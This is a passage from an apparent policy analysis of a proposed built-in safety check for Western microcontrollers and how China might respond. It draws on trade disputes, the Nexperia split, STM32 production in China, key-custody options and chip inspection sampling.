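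Beijing could criticize a microcontroller with a mandatory check more easily than the H20. Nvidia could deny that the H20 had a kill switch, but Infineon would be selling a chip that could refuse commands, as a public law required. Restrictions on buying the chip would be harder to enforce, though. A few large companies buy most AI processors, while STMicroelectronics alone has more than 200,000 customers worldwide, so officials would have to use procurement rules and product standards instead of private instructions.

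The United States has the same fear about foreign-made electronics. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission has in principle barred imports and sales of foreign-made drones and home routers on security grounds, and more recently of foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots. An inverter turns direct current into alternating current, using much the same transistors, gate drivers and microcontrollers as a motor drive. The United States would find it hard to persuade China to accept foreign-controlled chips in its factories while barring foreign-made inverters itself.

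### The case against American gate drivers

China's anti-dumping investigation into American gate drivers and interface chips, which began on 13 September 2025, shows how Beijing can favour domestic parts. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than they cost at home. If $V$ is the normal price and $P$ the export price, the dumping margin is

$$m = \frac{V - P}{P}.$$

TrendForce cites Chinese press reports of alleged dumping margins of 302% for the interface chips and 459% for the gate drivers. At 459%, a driver that sells in China for $1 should cost $5.59, and a duty equal to the full margin would raise its price to that amount. The case also rested on a rise in Chinese imports of these American chips, from 1.16 billion in 2022 to 1.59 billion in 2024.

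The investigation covered only chips made on processes of 40 nanometres or larger. Sinolytics, a China-focused consultancy, points out that this threshold matches the strengths of Chinese manufacturing and so limits disruption in China. In *China's semiconductor strategy*, its analyst Catarata (2025) interprets the case as a sign of growing confidence in domestic chips. Targeting most microcontrollers would also cause limited disruption in China, because they too use mature nodes and have Chinese substitutes.

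The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said that Chinese industry had applied for the investigation. But when a reporter asked about it, the ministry first complained that the United States had "abused export controls" to hold back Chinese chips and AI. If Western governments enforced the check through export licences, Beijing could present it as another abuse of export controls.

Yicai Global's *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* estimated the potential gain for Chinese vendors but warned that structural challenges remained. The $350 million is more than GigaDevice earned from all its microcontrollers that year.

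Chinese vendors probably haven't received that windfall. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, had expected a final ruling in the anti-dumping case on 13 September 2026, but China agreed to end the case in the autumn 2025 trade deal. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation* (2025) lists no step after the public consultation ended on 28 November, about four weeks after the deal. Beijing was apparently willing to give up an advantage for its own chipmakers in return for American concessions. This is mildly encouraging for a negotiated check, since it suggests that China might also relax its preference for domestic chips in return for concessions.

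The Straits Times' *China extends probes into US trade barriers until December* reports that the two governments extended the wider truce in September, but only until 10 January. In August, while the truce was in force, China answered the American bans on equipment with five countermeasures, including tighter export controls on drone-related goods bound for the United States. A law on action checks would take years to pass and longer to reach the factories, so it would have to survive many rounds of truce and retaliation.

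### Nexperia and the control of a vendor

In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a maker of basic transistors and diodes, from its Chinese owner, Wingtech. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the government said it wanted to prevent the company from moving operations to China. According to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, American officials had warned they would put Nexperia on a trade blacklist unless its Chinese ownership ended.

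Beijing responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in Dongguan, China. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from Dongguan, its head in China told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). Within weeks, Honda had cut production at a plant in Canada and Mercedes-Benz was among the carmakers looking for alternatives, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Beijing lifted the block after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November.

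The governments backed down, but the company stayed split. A Dutch court had suspended Nexperia's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, in October. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), an overview by a law firm, says that the court upheld its interim measures in February 2026 and ordered an investigation into the company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* describes the other half of the split:

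- In October 2025 Nexperia's Chinese operations stopped following instructions from its head office in Nijmegen. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, and says it no longer controls them.
- In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion.
- In August a court in Dongguan froze the shares in the Chinese subsidiaries until 2029, which prevents anyone from selling or restructuring them without its consent.

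In November 2026 Nexperia sued in turn, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units. It alleges that they built a separate supply chain that competes with it. Wingtech rejects the claims, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

The Chinese subsidiaries broke away easily, which is the most worrying part for a built-in check. A Western law could require Infineon's board in Munich to put the check into every chip, and the board could pass the order on to its plant in Wuxi. If Beijing told the plant to ignore the order, its managers would have to choose between obeying head office and obeying a government that can arrest them. Head office would also lose control of any secret keys stored at the plant.

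Nexperia also shows how fast a Chinese operation can replace foreign inputs when it has to. Its Chinese units began looking for other sources of transistor wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026, less than a year later, they were qualifying domestic wafer suppliers, producing chips on 12-inch wafers and packaging again in Dongguan. But transistors and diodes are among the simplest chips. Microcontrollers are far more complex, and customers have written software for them, so a similar break with a microcontroller vendor would take much longer to repair.

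Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each and many companies make similar ones, yet their absence stopped car production. A sudden switch away from Western microcontrollers would hurt Chinese factories at least as badly, so Beijing has a reason to avoid one.

### STM32 chips made in China

STMicroelectronics has chosen to make microcontrollers in China for its customers there. According to TrendForce (2026), the company announced in 2024 that it would transfer a 40-nanometre process to the foundry Hua Hong under a "China-for-China" strategy. The process includes the chip's permanent memory, which is the difficult part to reproduce. In March 2026 STMicroelectronics announced that customers in China were receiving the first STM32 microcontrollers produced entirely there. Hua Hong makes the wafers, and STMicroelectronics' Shenzhen plant and local contractors package and test the chips.

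STMicroelectronics says the chips it makes in China have exactly the same design and technology as those it makes elsewhere, and that it is the first global chip company with such a dual supply chain. Production in China started with the high-performance STM32H7 series. The company plans to add two more series by the end of 2026: the H5, for uses such as pumps and power conversion, and the entry-level C5, for uses such as motor control. Several H5 models have TrustZone, so one of the series best suited to carry a check will soon be made in China.

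This arrangement slows the decline in vendor concentration. Chinese manufacturers that worry about sanctions or a shipping ban can now buy a Western-designed chip made in China, without rewriting their software for a GigaDevice chip. Local production doesn't remove the fear of a remote switch, because a chip made in China could still depend on a signature from abroad.

Making STM32 chips in China puts a Western product under Chinese jurisdiction. Beijing could order the Chinese line to leave out the check, install a different public key or stop exporting. Vendors commonly write keys into chips during final testing, which for these chips happens in China. An STM32 made there without the check would be a better substitute than any copy, because it would match the original's timing, electrical behaviour and pins.

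European and American law might not apply to a microcontroller that Hua Hong makes for a customer in Shenzhen. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products sold in the EU, and an export condition covers goods that leave the country imposing it, but this chip would be made and sold in China. Legislators would have to bind the chip's vendor wherever it operates, or claim authority over foreign-made goods that use their countries' technology, as the United States does for some advanced chips. Beijing would object to either approach.

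### How much concentration could disappear

The size of the loss depends on China's share of demand. Frost & Sullivan estimates that China buys 40% of the world's chips of all kinds. If the same is true of microcontrollers, and the five leaders supply 55% to 70% of the ones China buys, their Chinese sales are 22% to 28% of world microcontroller revenue. The table uses 25% in the earlier coverage model, with equipment that lasts 15 years and a compliant share that changes on the day the law takes effect.

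| Chinese response | Compliant share of world sales | Coverage after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 53% |
| Domestic vendors take half the leaders' sales in China | 68% | 45% |
| They take all of them | 55% | 37% |
| They also take a tenth of the leaders' sales elsewhere | 50% | 33% |

In practice, customers would leave over several years, so these figures overstate the loss in the first decade. They still show that a Chinese boycott alone could cause most of the loss in the pessimistic case, without any growth in exports.

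Taking half of the leading vendors' sales in China would also bring domestic vendors about $2.8 billion a year, more than ten times GigaDevice's current microcontroller revenue. A vendor of that size could pay for the software tools, customer support and long-term testing that small Chinese firms lack.

There is less evidence for how quickly Chinese manufacturers would switch to domestic microcontrollers. GigaDevice's price cuts have barely changed its world share, and foreign vendors still lead in China after years of official support for domestic chips. A government order might speed up the switch, but the H20 episode is a poor guide because data centres can replace processors by buying new ones, while a manufacturer has to redesign its product to replace a microcontroller.

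The loss of sales in China also matters less than it appears from the world figures, because the countries that adopt the check are concerned with the machines in their own territory. If the maker of a pump in Chengdu switches to a vendor whose chips lack the check, a German waterworks is unaffected unless that maker exports pumps to Germany. The adopting countries can require the check in every machine sold in their territory, whichever vendor made the chip.

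This makes exports the critical step, and the barriers to them are uneven. The United States has barred some finished equipment, but in December 2025 it ended its trade investigation into Chinese mature-node chips and postponed any new tariffs until 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *The United States has ended the previous government's investigation into chip trade* (2025). A Chinese chip can therefore enter the American market as a component more easily than a Chinese robot can as a product. If Western governments required the check only of their own vendors and not of imported machines, any manufacturer that used an unchecked Chinese chip would gain an advantage.

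### Why Chinese vendors might take part

A rule that applied to finished machines would give Chinese vendors a commercial reason to build the check. China exports huge numbers of pumps, fans, power tools and household appliances. If Europe and Japan accepted only machines with the check, Chinese manufacturers would need checked chips for the models they sell there. If a fifth of GigaDevice's microcontrollers ended up in such machines, about $52 million of its yearly revenue would depend on offering the check. GigaDevice would probably make two versions of its most popular chips and keep selling the unchecked version in China.

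Chinese vendors already accept outside rules in order to sell abroad, including the car industry's safety standard and, soon, the Cyber Resilience Act.

Beijing also has security reasons to want a check. Chinese factories install more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined, so an attacker able to take over thousands of machines would find the most targets in China. The government already requires a simple check in civilian drones, whose mandatory safety standard, GB 42590-2023, calls for an electronic fence that keeps them out of restricted areas, whereas US law never required DJI's no-fly zones.

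China has also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, so it has accepted the export control behind the 600-hertz cap on ordinary motor drives.

These examples give only limited support to the case for a global check, because no foreigner controls enforcement in either one. China enforces the electronic fence itself, and each member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group applies the controls through its own licences. Beijing also tightened its recent drone controls in retaliation for American trade measures, and using safety controls in trade disputes makes it harder for other governments to trust later ones.

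### Who could say no

A scheme that both sides could accept has to settle who can refuse a command, because anyone who can block a dangerous act in a foreign factory can also shut the factory down, however the keys are arranged.

| Arrangement | Can a foreign government stop a Chinese factory? | Can Beijing approve what others would refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| One key, held abroad | Yes | No |
| Shared keys, both sides must sign | Yes, by not signing | No |
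| Shared keys, either side may sign | No | Yes |
| National keys | No | Yes, for machines that accept the Chinese key |
| Fixed ceiling without a key | No | Only by having different chips made |

National keys are the most realistic arrangement for everyday approvals. All the chips could have the same circuitry, and each would trust the public key of the country where the machine operates. An attacker who broke into a factory in China would have to get past Chinese key custodians, and the same would hold in other countries. A machine that crossed a border would need a new key before it could run, which the importer could arrange as part of the sale. This would be harder to manage for second-hand machines, and a well-placed thief could install a key whose custodians were more willing to approve his requests.

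The check would no longer restrain governments, because a state that wanted to use its own machines for harm could sign for them itself. Critics who hope that provable contracts will restrain every actor, including states, would see this as a serious defeat. But the check would still provide most of its protection against a takeover, where the attacker is an intruder and the local authorities want to keep the intruder out.

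Shared keys would suit rare decisions, such as raising a limit that every country's chips enforce. If both sides had to sign, neither could loosen the limit alone, and if one refused, the old limit would stay in force and machines would keep running. Adding a neutral third keyholder and requiring any two of the three signatures would avoid deadlock. However, the neutral party would then decide every dispute between the other two, and neither government is likely to trust it that far.

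A fixed frequency ceiling has the best chance of being accepted by China because it needs no key and contains nothing that anyone could switch off from abroad. Each side could bench-test it by commanding a frequency above the ceiling and measuring the chip's output.

### Letting the other side look inside

A bench test can show that a chip enforces its ceiling, but it can't rule out a hidden function, which was the fear behind the H20 summons. A vendor's denial won't settle that fear either. Both sides would need to read the design of the checking circuit, compare it with real chips, and confirm that no other part of the chip can interfere with the circuit.

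The circuit is small enough to publish. A standards body could release its source code and a proof that it follows the specification, and anyone could run the proof checker. Publication would weaken security only slightly, because the private key stays outside the chip. The rest of a commercial microcontroller would be harder to disclose, since vendors treat those designs as trade secrets and have good reason to fear copying in China. They might let a foreign laboratory inspect the full design under strict conditions, as some software companies let governments read their source code.

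Comparing the design with a finished chip means grinding the chip away layer by layer and photographing each layer with a microscope. Mature nodes help here because a 40-nanometre chip has larger features and fewer transistors than an AI processor. The inspection destroys the chip, though, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of a shipment contains a secret change, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen chips all look clean is

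$$(1 - f)^n.$$

If the vendor altered every chip, examining one would reveal it. If it altered 1%, the laboratory would need to examine 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, which would be extremely expensive. An intelligence agency that wanted to sabotage ten particular pumps could tamper with only the chips meant for them, and sampling would almost certainly miss those chips.

Making the chips domestically would reduce that risk, and STMicroelectronics' two supply chains show that a vendor can produce one design in two jurisdictions. Each side could have its own foundry make the published checking circuit, then load its own public key and test the chips itself. China would then trust chips made by Hua Hong, and Europe would trust chips made in a European fab. Machines imported from the other side would still contain its chips, so each side would need to inspect the other's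 factories.

In August, as one of its countermeasures, China suspended the regular factory inspections that American certification bodies carry out for China Compulsory Certification, the approval that many products need before they can be sold there. If a mandatory check depended on similar inspections, a dispute about drones or routers could interrupt them. A scheme could make each approval of a chip design valid for several years, so that machines kept running and factories kept shipping during a dispute.
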